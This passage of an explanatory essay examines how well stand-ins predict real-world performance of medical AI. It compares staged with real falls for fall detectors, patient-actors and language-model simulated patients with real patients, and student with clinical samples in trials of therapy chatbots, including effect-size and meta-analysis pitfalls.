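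For a test on imitated patients to predict performance with real ones, the imitation has to reproduce the features that the system relies on, such as the jolt that a fall detector measures. It also has to reproduce how much those features vary between patients, since a system may handle typical patients and fail on others. The features must also relate to the true condition as they do in patients, so that a simulated patient labelled "mildly depressed" answers like a mildly depressed person. The imitation can differ greatly from a patient in other ways without invalidating the test.

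### Staged falls and real falls

A fall detector is a small motion sensor, usually worn at the waist, with software that raises an alarm when the wearer's movements look like a fall. It is meant for older people who may be unable to get up or reach a phone. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of wear. Most developers had therefore asked healthy volunteers, in one case two martial arts students, to fall on purpose.

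Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls by patients. Several had come close to 100% sensitivity on staged falls, but the mean sensitivity of all 13 on the real falls was 57%. Two algorithms inflated that mean because their thresholds had been set on these same 29 falls to catch every one. With those thresholds, they mistook more than 80% of active minutes for falls. The other 11 caught 49% of the real falls on average, as calculated from the published predictive values. The best of those 11 had caught all 240 falls staged by young volunteers, but it caught 24 of the 29 real ones.

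A volunteer expects and intends the fall and lands on something soft, whereas a patient is trying not to fall and may grab at furniture or take a rescuing step on the way down. Some of the patients hit a wall, a bed or a desk first, and some ended up on their knees or buttocks. Many fall-detection algorithms required a hard impact followed by a lying posture, so they missed falls with a weak impact and falls after which the person never lay flat. Adding further conditions, such as a minimum speed before the impact, tended to make an algorithm miss more falls. The staged falls were correctly labelled, since the person did go down, but the movements were too forceful and too alike to represent patients' falls.

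Nine patients accounted for 30 of the 32 falls originally recorded. Nearly all the falls came from people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that affects about 5 in 100,000 people and often causes falls. More than half of the falls were backwards. Someone who trips on a rug may fall differently, so the 57% figure is a poor estimate for older people in general.

Other fall detectors have also performed worse on real falls than on staged ones. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites a device that caught 25% of real falls, although its manufacturer had reported a sensitivity of 94% on staged ones, and a pendant that caught 19% of falls in a nursing home. In *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm*, Scheurer, Koch and colleagues (2019) tested a detector they had built on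 young people's staged falls, and it caught 3 of 11 real falls by people in their eighties. They then used the real recordings to choose new measurements and thresholds, and the second version caught 16 of 20 falls.

In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) did well without training their software on real falls. They had young volunteers watch videos of falls in care homes and imitate them. Earlier volunteers had mostly toppled over from a standing position, whereas about half of the filmed falls happened while walking, and the most common cause was a badly judged shift of weight. The young volunteers also acted out losing their balance and recovering it, so that the software would learn to ignore near-falls.

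| Detector | Developed on | Real falls caught | False alarms per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untuned algorithm in Bagalà and colleagues | Staged falls | 24 of 29 | about 21 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, first version | Staged falls | 3 of 11 | 0.3 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, second version | Real falls | 16 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Aziz and colleagues | Imitations of filmed falls | 8 of 10 | 5 to 15 |
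| Palmerini and colleagues | Real falls | 116 of 143 | 56 |

Aziz and colleagues tested their detector on only ten falls, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They also used machine learning, while most of the older algorithms used fixed thresholds, so the better imitations may explain only part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that volunteers can be useful if they copy what happens to patients rather than what is convenient to stage in a laboratory.

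The false-alarm figures are hard to compare because the wearers differed so much. Scheurer and colleagues recorded very frail people day and night, and sleeping people seldom set off an alarm. Palmerini and colleagues recorded only daytime hours. Their detector had a near-perfect AUC of 0.993 but gave more than one false alarm every two hours. A stricter threshold reduced this to about one every 17 hours, but the detector then caught only 54% of the falls.

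Testing on real falls does not guarantee that a result will hold in another dataset, either. Palmerini and colleagues also tested an older algorithm on the real falls in their dataset. It detected 30% of them, compared with 80% of the real falls in its developers' own study.

### Patient-actors and clinic patients

Medical schools have long tested students on trained actors who play patients from a written case. Google tested AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, the same way before the Boston clinic study. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE's diagnostic reasoning with actors was comparable to that of primary care doctors and in some respects better.

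Physicians assessed AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and treatment plans for clinic patients without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's first suggestion was the final diagnosis, or very close to it, in 55 of 98 cases (56%).

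Too much else changed between the actor studies and the clinic study to conclude that AMIE loses a little of its advantage when the patients are real. The clinic study used a newer version of AMIE, and the team switched it to a smaller model after 50 patients because the replies were slow. The doctors' working conditions also differed. In the actor studies they worked by text chat, which is not how they normally see patients, while the Boston doctors held ordinary appointments and had AMIE's notes available, although in 16 of the 60 surveys completed after appointments the doctor reported not having had a chance to read them. The comparison with doctors was therefore harder for AMIE in Boston for reasons unrelated to the use of actors.

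Testing with actors also has an advantage over testing with patients, because the correct diagnosis is written into the case. In Boston, 52 of the 98 final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. AMIE tended to score higher on these. The illnesses may have been simpler, or AMIE's list may have influenced some of the doctors, with no test result to contradict them.

Real patients do things that a case writer might not think to include in a script. The Boston study had to exclude two people who wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem. Another patient's symptoms went away before the appointment.

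The actor studies do not seem to have been badly misleading about AMIE, at least for patients who resemble the actors. The Boston study's entry criteria excluded some of the patients who are hardest to interview by text. About half of its participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. It is still unknown whether the actor results would hold for the patients who did not take part.

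Text chat also suits actors particularly well, because the system receives only words. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the loss of visual and auditory information as a basic limit of the text version. A system that watches and listens would be harder to test with actors, because they cannot reproduce physical signs such as the bluish skin that can accompany shortness of breath. Google's specialist-level tests of AMIE in oncology, cardiology and ophthalmology have also used actors. Its ongoing nationwide randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, should provide more evidence about ordinary patients.

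### Simulated patients with realistic ways of talking

Actors have to be trained and paid, while a language model can play any number of patients. Early simulated patients tended to be articulate and cooperative, and gave a complete history as soon as the chatbot asked. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) compared this idealized patient with 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion.

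They then built a simulator that models the medical facts, the patient's emotional state, their conversational strategy and their communication style separately. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Matos and colleagues used five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four language models judged urgency. Communication style alone could significantly change the result.

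The simulator stores the medical facts separately from the manner of speaking, so a researcher can change one and keep the other. This is almost impossible with real patients, because anxious patients, for example, may also be sicker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a patient's style affects the models' responses. It is weaker evidence about how many real patients would get the wrong advice, since that depends on how common each style is and whether real people with that style would answer the model's questions as the simulator does.

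In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) made simulated patients deliberately difficult. A patient might forget when the pain began, use the wrong word for a symptom, ramble, panic, insist on a diagnosis from the internet or conceal their drinking. Each patient had two of these problems, at mild to fairly severe levels. The diagnostic accuracy of seven language models was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with ideal patients, and conversations were 34% to 55% longer.

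A second program checked each reply against the patient's medical record, so that a simulated patient told to be confused would not invent a new illness. With this check, 93.3% of the facts were preserved when both problems were fairly severe, compared with 99.6% for ideal patients, so a small part of the fall in accuracy may come from altered facts. Most of it probably comes from facts that the patient forgot, described vaguely or withheld. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, rewriting cases in a patient's voice while keeping every fact changed accuracy by only 2 or 3 points.

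The drop of 15 to 25 points is not a reliable estimate of the gap between simulated and real patients. Mansouri and colleagues based their six kinds of difficulty on medical literature, but they chose the severity levels themselves and gave every patient exactly two problems. The drop would be smaller in a clinic where most patients describe their symptoms clearly. Their result does show that a model can depend heavily on a cooperative patient, which is useful to know before testing it on people.

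### Simulated patients who all have the same depression

Simulated patients can each sound natural and still be too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) tested for this by having 17 language models answer questionnaires as people with a given severity of illness, then comparing their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. Without this matching, a difference in symptoms might only reflect a difference in severity.

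Their measure of variety takes two respondents with the same total and adds up how far apart they are on each question:

D(t) = average of |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₉ − y₉|

Here x and y are the answers of two randomly chosen people whose PHQ-9 total is t. Suppose both score 9. If one answers 1 to every question and the other answers 3 to three questions and 0 to the remaining six, their answers differ by 2 on three questions and by 1 on six, for a total difference of 12. If both answer 1 to every question, the difference is 0.

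At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the answers of two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two sets of answers from the same model. The models reached these totals by giving nearly every symptom a mid-range score. They reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, whereas many real people with the same totals lacked at least one of the eight. Across all the questionnaires in the study, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers.

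The researchers explain this with a limit from information theory:

variety of the answers ≤ information in the instructions + randomness of the single answers

An instruction that names one of four severities contains at most 2 bits of information, enough to distinguish four kinds of patient. Any further variety has to come from the models' answers to individual questions, which were very predictable. Each PHQ-9 question has four possible answers, so the randomness of an answer can be at most 2 bits. It averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits for the models and 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, this corresponds to at most 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets for the models (2 to the power of 9 × 0.29 is about 6) and roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

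More detailed instructions helped only partly. In seven models, the median variety of answers was 16% of the human level with a one-line instruction, 23% with an added biography and 48% when the model was first given five real people's answer sheets. Personas that clinicians had approved for a published simulator reached 41%. Larger models did not reliably give more varied answers, so newer ones may well have the same problem.

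Adding random noise makes the models' answers more varied but doesn't solve the problem, because real symptoms occur in combinations and noise makes the models' combinations even less like those of real people.

#### People who fake symptoms

The study also compared the models with people who pretended to be injured. In an existing dataset, 69 injured university students filled in a 20-item questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. Another 39 students without injuries answered as if they were injured, to get a tuition discount they were not entitled to. At the same total score, the students who faked answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03). For models playing an injured student, this ratio was never above 0.37.

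Students who were pretending gave more realistic patterns of answers than any of the 17 models. This gives only limited support for using student volunteers, because the genuine group were injured students rather than psychiatric patients, the data come from a single study, and filling in a form is much easier than keeping up a performance in conversation.

#### The effect on an assessment chatbot

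To see whether this uniformity matters, the researchers put simulated patients through a clinical interview and used a language model to rate their depressive symptoms. They gave some simulated patients only a severity level, such as "moderate", and others a real person's PHQ-9 answers as private background.

The patients who had received only a severity level had almost all of the eight symptoms, so a useless assessment tool that reported every symptom as present would have scored nearly perfectly on them. The patients with real answers lacked 18.8% of the symptoms. For them, the useless tool would have been right 81% of the time, while the tool under test was right 96% to 98% of the time. Only the second group made it possible to distinguish the tool under test from a useless one. The first group has the same weakness as a diagnostic study with no healthy controls, which cannot measure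 specificity.

The simulated patients made the tool's recognition of symptoms look good in a way that could not be tested, but they made its judgement of severity look worse than it was. The tool chose the correct severity range for 20% to 26% of the simulated patients that had been given only a severity level, compared with 42% to 61% of those given real answers. The main reason is that the models overstated the symptoms. Models instructed to simulate mild depression had a median PHQ-9 total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9. A tool that rated such a patient as moderately depressed would have interpreted the answers correctly but been marked wrong.

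Giving the model a real person's answers recovered half to two thirds of the variety in those answers. It also gives researchers a better label than a single word, because they can score the tool against the symptoms the patient was given.

### Simulated patients who recover too quickly

Questionnaires do not show how a patient changes during a conversation, which is what matters for a therapy chatbot. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared human conversations about depression with those produced by seven language models in two published simulators. The people wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulated patients wrote 64 to 319, depending on the model and simulator.

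The simulated patients also improved much faster than the real people. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the real people were describing their problem in a repetitive, stuck way. The simulated patients had mostly moved on to reflecting on their feelings and reinterpreting events by about the third turn. Their mood rose steadily from negative to positive, while the real people sent many neutral messages and changed less. A therapy chatbot tested on such simulated patients could appear to help them regardless of what it wrote.

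Some of the speed may be due to the therapist. Hoang and colleagues used a language model as the therapist for the simulated patients, but not in the human conversations. A different model gave similar results, though a human therapist might have slowed the simulated patients down.

The human conversations also came from actors and crowd workers, because real therapy transcripts are hard to obtain. *PSI-Bench* therefore measures how closely one imitation resembles another. If the actors exaggerated their distress or cooperated more than patients do, a simulator could score well by copying them, so a high score would not show that it behaves like a patient. The large differences in length and pace are still informative, because the simulated patients did not match even people playing patients.

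### Why a convincing simulator may still predict badly

Developers usually check a simulator by asking people whether it seems realistic. For *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain discharge instructions, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated, among other things, whether each patient's language suited their level of education. This can catch an obviously bad simulator, but a physician who meets patients one at a time will find it hard to notice that too many of them have the same symptoms, since each may be believable.

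Judges also miss differences that are easy to measure. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) found that people identified replies from simulated patients at a rate below chance, perhaps because they tended to assume that a reply was human. Yet an analysis of more than 2,000 turns found that the simulated patients were more formal than the humans and less varied in emotion. The judges' failure therefore reflects their own limits as well as the simulator's realism. Even the 20 mental health professionals in the *PSI-Bench* study agreed only moderately with one another about which of two simulated patients was more lifelike.

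It is more useful to ask clinicians whether a simulated patient has the condition it is supposed to have. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the suicide risk of simulated users, and 71.6% of their 208 ratings matched the level the developers had assigned. Nearly all the others were off by one level. The clinicians found the way these users communicated only "somewhat realistic". The mismatches are probably the more serious flaw in a test of whether a chatbot recognises suicide risk, because a chatbot that agreed with the clinicians would sometimes be marked wrong.

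None of these checks shows whether a chatbot that does well with simulated patients will do well with real ones. To find out, researchers would have to run the same chatbots with both. They would take several chatbots of different quality, finish the simulator before seeing any results from patients, and score both sets of conversations in the same way. They could then compare:

- the average accuracy, which shows whether the simulator can be used to estimate how often a chatbot will be right;
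- the ranking of the chatbots, which shows whether it can be used to choose between them;
- the kinds of patient with whom each chatbot fails, which shows whether it can be used to find dangerous weaknesses.

A simulation may predict one aspect of real performance but not another. The Oxford trial's simulated users did better than people on average, and their results gave little indication of which cases people would find difficult. Tests on staged falls greatly overstated how well fall detectors worked, but the algorithm with a perfect score on them was also the best of the untuned algorithms on Bagalà and colleagues' real falls. Someone who used staged falls just to choose a detector might therefore have chosen well.

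A simulator is less likely to rank chatbots correctly by luck when there are more of them. One that ranked at random would put two chatbots in the right order half the time, but five only once in 120 attempts on average.

Old transcripts are a limited substitute for new patients, because a patient's replies depend on what the chatbot asked. Researchers could use Matos and colleagues' real conversations to test whether the same chatbot gives simulated patients the same urgency ratings as real ones, but not to learn what the real patients would have told a chatbot that asked different questions.

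A simulator that passes validation may still fail when the chatbot changes. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, simulated users reveal their symptoms gradually, play down the risk and can end the conversation early. They mostly ended it early when they were satisfied with the answer, but real users leave for other reasons too. If a developer adds ten questions to make a chatbot safer, simulated users like these will probably answer all ten, and the test will not show how many patients would have given up.

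## Treatment effects of therapy chatbots in students and in patients

Researchers need human participants to test whether a therapy chatbot relieves depression, because a simulated patient cannot recover. They usually assign volunteers at random to the chatbot or to a comparator, such as an e-book or a waitlist, and compare symptoms some weeks later. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial, but other people may benefit more or less. An effect modifier is a characteristic, such as severity or age, that changes the size of a treatment's effect. If severity is an effect modifier, an otherwise sound trial in mildly distressed students will produce the wrong estimate of the effect in severely depressed patients.

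### Effect modifiers and the need for a control group

Effect modifiers are easy to confuse with characteristics that only predict who will improve. The figures in this invented trial are average improvements in PHQ-9 points.

| Symptoms at the start | Improvement with the chatbot | Improvement on the waitlist | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Severe | 7 | 5 | 2 |

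Severely depressed people improve more than twice as much as mildly depressed people, but most of their improvement has causes unrelated to the chatbot, such as regression to the mean. The chatbot's effect is 2 points in both groups, so it does not vary with severity.

If the severe group instead improved by 9 points with the chatbot, the effect in that group would be 4 points. The average effect would then depend on the proportion of participants with mild symptoms. It would be 2.2 points in a student sample where 90% have mild symptoms, and 3.4 points in a clinic where 30% do.

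*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of a generative chatbot, found larger predicted improvements in people whose symptoms were worse at the start. The chatbot may help these people more, but the study had no control group. It compared participants only with their own earlier scores, so it cannot show how much they would have improved without the chatbot.

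### Floor effects and the spread of scores

Even if a chatbot works equally well for everyone, its measured benefit can differ between samples. One reason is the floor effect, since the lowest possible PHQ-9 score is 0 and a student who starts at 3 can improve by at most 3 points. Even well above the floor, a chatbot that removed a quarter of everyone's symptoms would lower an average score of 16 by 4 points but an average score of 8 by only 2.

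The other reason is the way researchers report benefit. Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

d = (average score in the comparison group − average score in the chatbot group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Many reviews use Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size (about 3% in a trial of 30 people). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

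Cohen's d divides the difference between group means by the standard deviation, so the same difference gives a larger d when scores are less spread out. A 2-point benefit on the PHQ-9 is d = 0.50 if the standard deviation is 4, and 0.33 if it is 6. Students recruited without regard to symptoms may have a narrow spread because most of them score low, while a clinic's patients can range from nearly recovered to severely ill. The same 2 points would then look like a medium effect in the students and a fairly small one in the patients.

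The two distortions can partly cancel each other out. For the chatbot that removes a quarter of symptoms, d would be 0.50 in students who average 8 points with a standard deviation of 4, and 0.67 in patients who average 16 with a standard deviation of 6. The patients improve by twice as many points (4 versus 2), but their d is only a third higher. Looking up the benefit in points and the starting scores therefore helps when comparing trials.

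### The early student trials

The early trials tested chatbots that used mostly pre-written replies. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) studied Woebot, which taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in short daily conversations. They recruited 70 people through a flyer on a US university community's social media, aimed at students who considered themselves depressed or anxious. Participants did not need a diagnosis or a minimum questionnaire score. The researchers assigned half to Woebot and half to an e-book about depression in college students.

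After about two weeks, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9, 2.5 points lower than the e-book group (d = 0.44). Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The result is somewhat uncertain because 31% of the e-book group and 9% of the Woebot group provided no final data, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues called their sample "nonclinical", but 46% of the students scored in the moderately severe or severe range for depression when they joined. The average score across the sample was about 14, so a floor effect is unlikely to have mattered much. A high score is not a diagnosis, but many of these students probably had more than brief distress.

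Students in the trial of Tess, another chatbot, had much milder symptoms. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which recruited 75 students from 15 US universities, again without requiring a minimum score. The three groups' average PHQ-9 scores ranged from 6.7 to 8.2 at the start. One group used Tess for two weeks with daily messages, another used it for four weeks with less frequent messages, and the third received the same e-book as in the Woebot trial. Only the group with daily messages had a significant reduction in depression compared with the e-book group.

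Fulmer and colleagues reported d = 0.68 for Tess and suggested that its mix of therapies might explain why this was higher than Woebot's 0.44. The difference may also come from the spread of scores, since the standard deviation at the start was about 4.6 points in the Tess trial and about 6 in the Woebot trial. If 0.68 is based on a standard deviation of 4.6, it represents roughly 3 points. That would be d = 0.52 among the Woebot students, which would remove most of Tess's apparent advantage. The Tess group with daily messages also started 1.5 points below the e-book group, which biases any comparison of final scores in Tess's favor.

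Fulmer and colleagues acknowledged that their participants had mild symptoms and that Tess still needed testing in people with clinical levels of depression and anxiety.

### Therabot and clinical-level symptoms

The best-known trial in more severely affected people tested Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They screened participants for major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist.

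Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), describes these participants as people "diagnosed with" one of the conditions, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) says they reported clinically significant symptoms themselves. The second, more cautious description is probably the better one to rely on. The trial is evidence about adults with substantial symptoms who responded to an online advertisement, some of whom might not have been diagnosed by a psychiatrist.

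*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary on the mental health research blog National Elf Service, gives the results for depression. PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waitlist, so the benefit was 3.5 points. The waitlist group's improvement was more than 40% as large as the Therabot group's. At eight weeks, the benefit was 3.7 points.

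The size of a standardised effect depends on which standard deviation is used. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025), a review, lists Therabot's effect on depression as about 0.85, which is large. But dividing Therabot's benefit of 3.5 points by the standard deviation of the changes in score, about 6.1, gives 0.58. The higher figure may come from a different standard deviation or a statistical model. Comparing Therabot's 0.85 with Woebot's 0.44 makes Therabot look almost twice as effective, but the benefits were 3.5 and 2.5 points.

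The remaining 1-point difference cannot be attributed to the participants either, because Therabot was a newer kind of chatbot, people used it for twice as long, and the comparison group received nothing to read. The trial is evidence against the view that chatbots help only people with mild symptoms. But it does not show how patients in ordinary clinics would respond, since about 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and only about 27% were receiving any treatment.

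Comparison with a waitlist also does not show whether a specialised therapy chatbot is needed or a general one would do. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a generative therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention in 147 adults. After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores were lower with both the therapy chatbot (d = 0.47) and ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than with no intervention, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either. The team recruited partly through a wellness app from the therapy chatbot's parent company and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the participants were mostly the sort of people who already look for such tools.

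### Trials with patients in care

Few trials have recruited patients who were already receiving care for depression. One of them, *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (Nicol, Wang and colleagues, 2022), assigned adolescents in primary care to a version of Woebot or a waitlist. Both groups kept receiving usual care from their doctors, so the trial measured what the chatbot added to that care, which is often what a clinic needs to know. A student trial may instead measure a chatbot's benefit over no help at all, which could be larger.

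*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes another trial in which four weeks of Woebot was no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression, but it gives no effect size and notes that no significance testing was reported. The review also appears to count the 2017 Woebot trial among its "treatment-seeking" studies, although that trial's researchers called the participants nonclinical.

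The most striking results from routine care are for Limbic Care, a generative chatbot that supports patients between therapy sessions. In an observational study of 244 patients in group CBT within England's National Health Service, described by Im and Woo, the recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among patients who used the chatbot, and fewer dropped out. The study involved patients in the intended setting, but those motivated enough to practise with a chatbot between sessions may well recover more often even without one, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to Limbic Care.

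Researchers have also tested chatbots in people with physical illnesses. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, for example, reports a randomised trial that gave Woebot to people with tinnitus for eight weeks. The app was no longer available by the time the report appeared. Such rapid turnover makes it harder to build up evidence, because a student trial and a patient trial of the same chatbot may be years apart, if the second happens at all.

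### Three meta-analyses of sample type

With so few direct comparisons, reviewers have compared trials in different kinds of people. They usually call a sample clinical if participants have a diagnosis, subclinical if they have symptoms without one, and nonclinical if they have neither. Three recent meta-analyses did this for depression:

- Feng, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, covered people aged 12 to 25;
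- Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, covered CBT chatbots for adults;
- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, covered CBT chatbots for adults with symptoms and appeared in November 2026.

In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval and the number of trials.

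| Review | Clinical | Subclinical | Nonclinical | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0.91 (−0.11 to 1.94; 1 trial) | 0.74 (0.50 to 0.98; 6) | 0.04 (−0.38 to 0.46; 2) | 0.02 |
| Hang and colleagues | 0.32 (−0.01 to 0.64; 3) | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68; 8) | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32; 2) | 0.07 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.58; 3) | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.36; 6) | 0.47 (−0.40 to 1.34; 1) | 0.67 |

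Feng and colleagues' results look like a floor effect, with chatbots substantially helping young people who have symptoms but not those who don't. This is plausible, and Hang and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. But the nonclinical estimate of 0.04 comes from two trials, and its interval includes a moderate benefit.

Feng and colleagues had also removed one student trial as an outlier before comparing the groups, which raised the overall effect from 0.50 to 0.61. Their abstract attributes the 0.61 to an adjustment for publication bias, but it came from leaving out this trial. The trial compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a much older conversational program. Outperforming another chatbot is harder than outperforming a waitlist, so the trial may have been an outlier because of its comparator rather than its participants.

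Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of sample, but this does not show that chatbots work equally well in all of them. By a rough calculation from their intervals, the effect in clinical samples could be from 0.17 smaller to 0.38 larger than in subclinical samples. The effects are around 0.2 to 0.3, so that range includes almost every difference a clinician would want to rule out.

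#### What counts as a clinical sample

The three trials classed as clinical in the review by Yuan and colleagues recruited women who had recently given birth, people with irritable bowel syndrome and people with panic symptoms. None of them shows how well a chatbot works in people who are being treated for depression. The average effect on depression, 0.34, also describes none of the three groups well. The effect was 0.19 in the panic trial, and the review's other subgroup results imply effects of about 0.04 for the new mothers and about 1.1 for the people with irritable bowel syndrome.

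Hang and colleagues counted any diagnosed illness as clinical, including physical ones, so one of the three trials they classed as clinical enrolled people with arthritis or diabetes. Another tested a program intended to support depression treatment but had only 27 participants.

The reviews also differ in how they classify individual trials. Yuan and colleagues classed the trial in new mothers as clinical, but Hang and colleagues classed it as nonclinical. They disagreed too about a trial of ageing workers with stress and anxiety and a trial of Chinese adults. When each group has only a few trials, moving one can noticeably change the result.

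None of the three meta-analyses includes the Therabot trial. Most of the chatbots they cover select replies from a prepared set, and Hang and colleagues caution against generalising their findings directly to generative systems. The comparison between students and patients therefore mostly covers older chatbots.

### Why younger people seem to benefit more

Yuan and colleagues found a significantly larger average effect in four trials with younger adults (0.58) than in six trials with middle-aged adults (0.17; p = 0.004). Hang and colleagues also found smaller effects in older samples, with the effect falling by about 0.02 for each additional year of average age. Age itself might change the effect if, for instance, younger people are more used to discussing personal matters by text. If it does, student trials will overstate the benefit for a typical outpatient even if both groups are equally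 depressed.

However, the trials differed in more than age. All four trials with younger adults compared the chatbot with a book or e-book, but only one of the other six did. The four were also small, with 56 to 84 participants each, and small trials in this review tended to report larger effects. This can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Age, comparator and trial size varied together, so it is unclear from the review which of them mattered.

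There also seems to be an error in the grouping. Yuan and colleagues define young adults as 18 to 29 years old and list five trials in that range, but their younger group contains only four. The missing one must be a trial in Malawi with 487 participants and an effect of 0.07, because the younger group's confidence interval is far too wide for a group that includes such a large trial. Moving it into the younger group changes the averages to about 0.25 for younger adults and 0.26 for middle-aged adults, and the age difference disappears. The age listed for the trial may be wrong and the grouping right, but the finding would still depend on the placement of a single trial.

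Earlier evidence does not settle the question. Two overlapping teams, Feng and colleagues and Hang and colleagues, cite the same 2023 meta-analysis to support opposite conclusions about age.

Comparisons like these are weak evidence because they are observational. Participants are randomised within each trial, but not between trials of younger and older people or of students and patients, so any other difference between the trials could explain the result. Reviewers are also more likely to find a difference by chance when they test many characteristics, and Yuan and colleagues tested eight. Comparing milder and more severe participants within one large trial would be better, because the chatbot, comparator and length of treatment would be the same for both groups.

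The variation between trials is more informative than the subgroup averages. Yuan and colleagues found an overall effect of 0.40 on depression, but calculated that the true effect in a comparable new trial could plausibly lie between 1.09 in favour of the chatbot and 0.30 against it. A clinic whose patients differ from those in the ten trials should expect at least as much uncertainty.

### The 2026 review of university students

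Restricting a review to students removes some of these differences but provides little evidence about anyone else. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included only university students and analysed weak and strong comparators separately. Against a waitlist or other low-intensity comparator, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.56) in three comparisons and anxiety by 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) in four. In two small trials, MYLO showed no reliable benefit over ELIZA for depression or anxiety, though the intervals were very wide.

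The early student studies were small pilots of scripted programs. A much larger trial tested KAI, a generative chatbot, on 995 Israeli students with psychological distress and compared it with both a waitlist and face-to-face group therapy.

The estimated effect on anxiety depends heavily on which trials are pooled. Shao and colleagues found a moderate benefit in students, while Yuan and colleagues found almost none (effect size 0.03) in a mix of students, other adults and patients. Students' anxiety may respond better to chatbots, but the difference could also arise because the two reviews pooled different chatbots and comparators.

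Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low when the comparator was weak and very low when it was another chatbot. They write that the results should not be generalised to crisis intervention, unsupervised clinical care or all types of chatbot. They also warn that analyses of people who finish a trial may overrepresent those who tolerated or benefited from the chatbot. The review is directly relevant to a university that wants to offer students something while they wait for counselling, but a psychiatric clinic would need other evidence.

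### Harms that small trials can miss

A chatbot can help most of its users and still seriously harm a few, so a good average effect does not show that it is safe. Trials of therapy chatbots often exclude people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe illness, who are probably among those most at risk. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress, and the Korean study of Luda Lee excluded students with suicidal thoughts. These exclusions protect participants, but the trials then provide no direct evidence about the people excluded.

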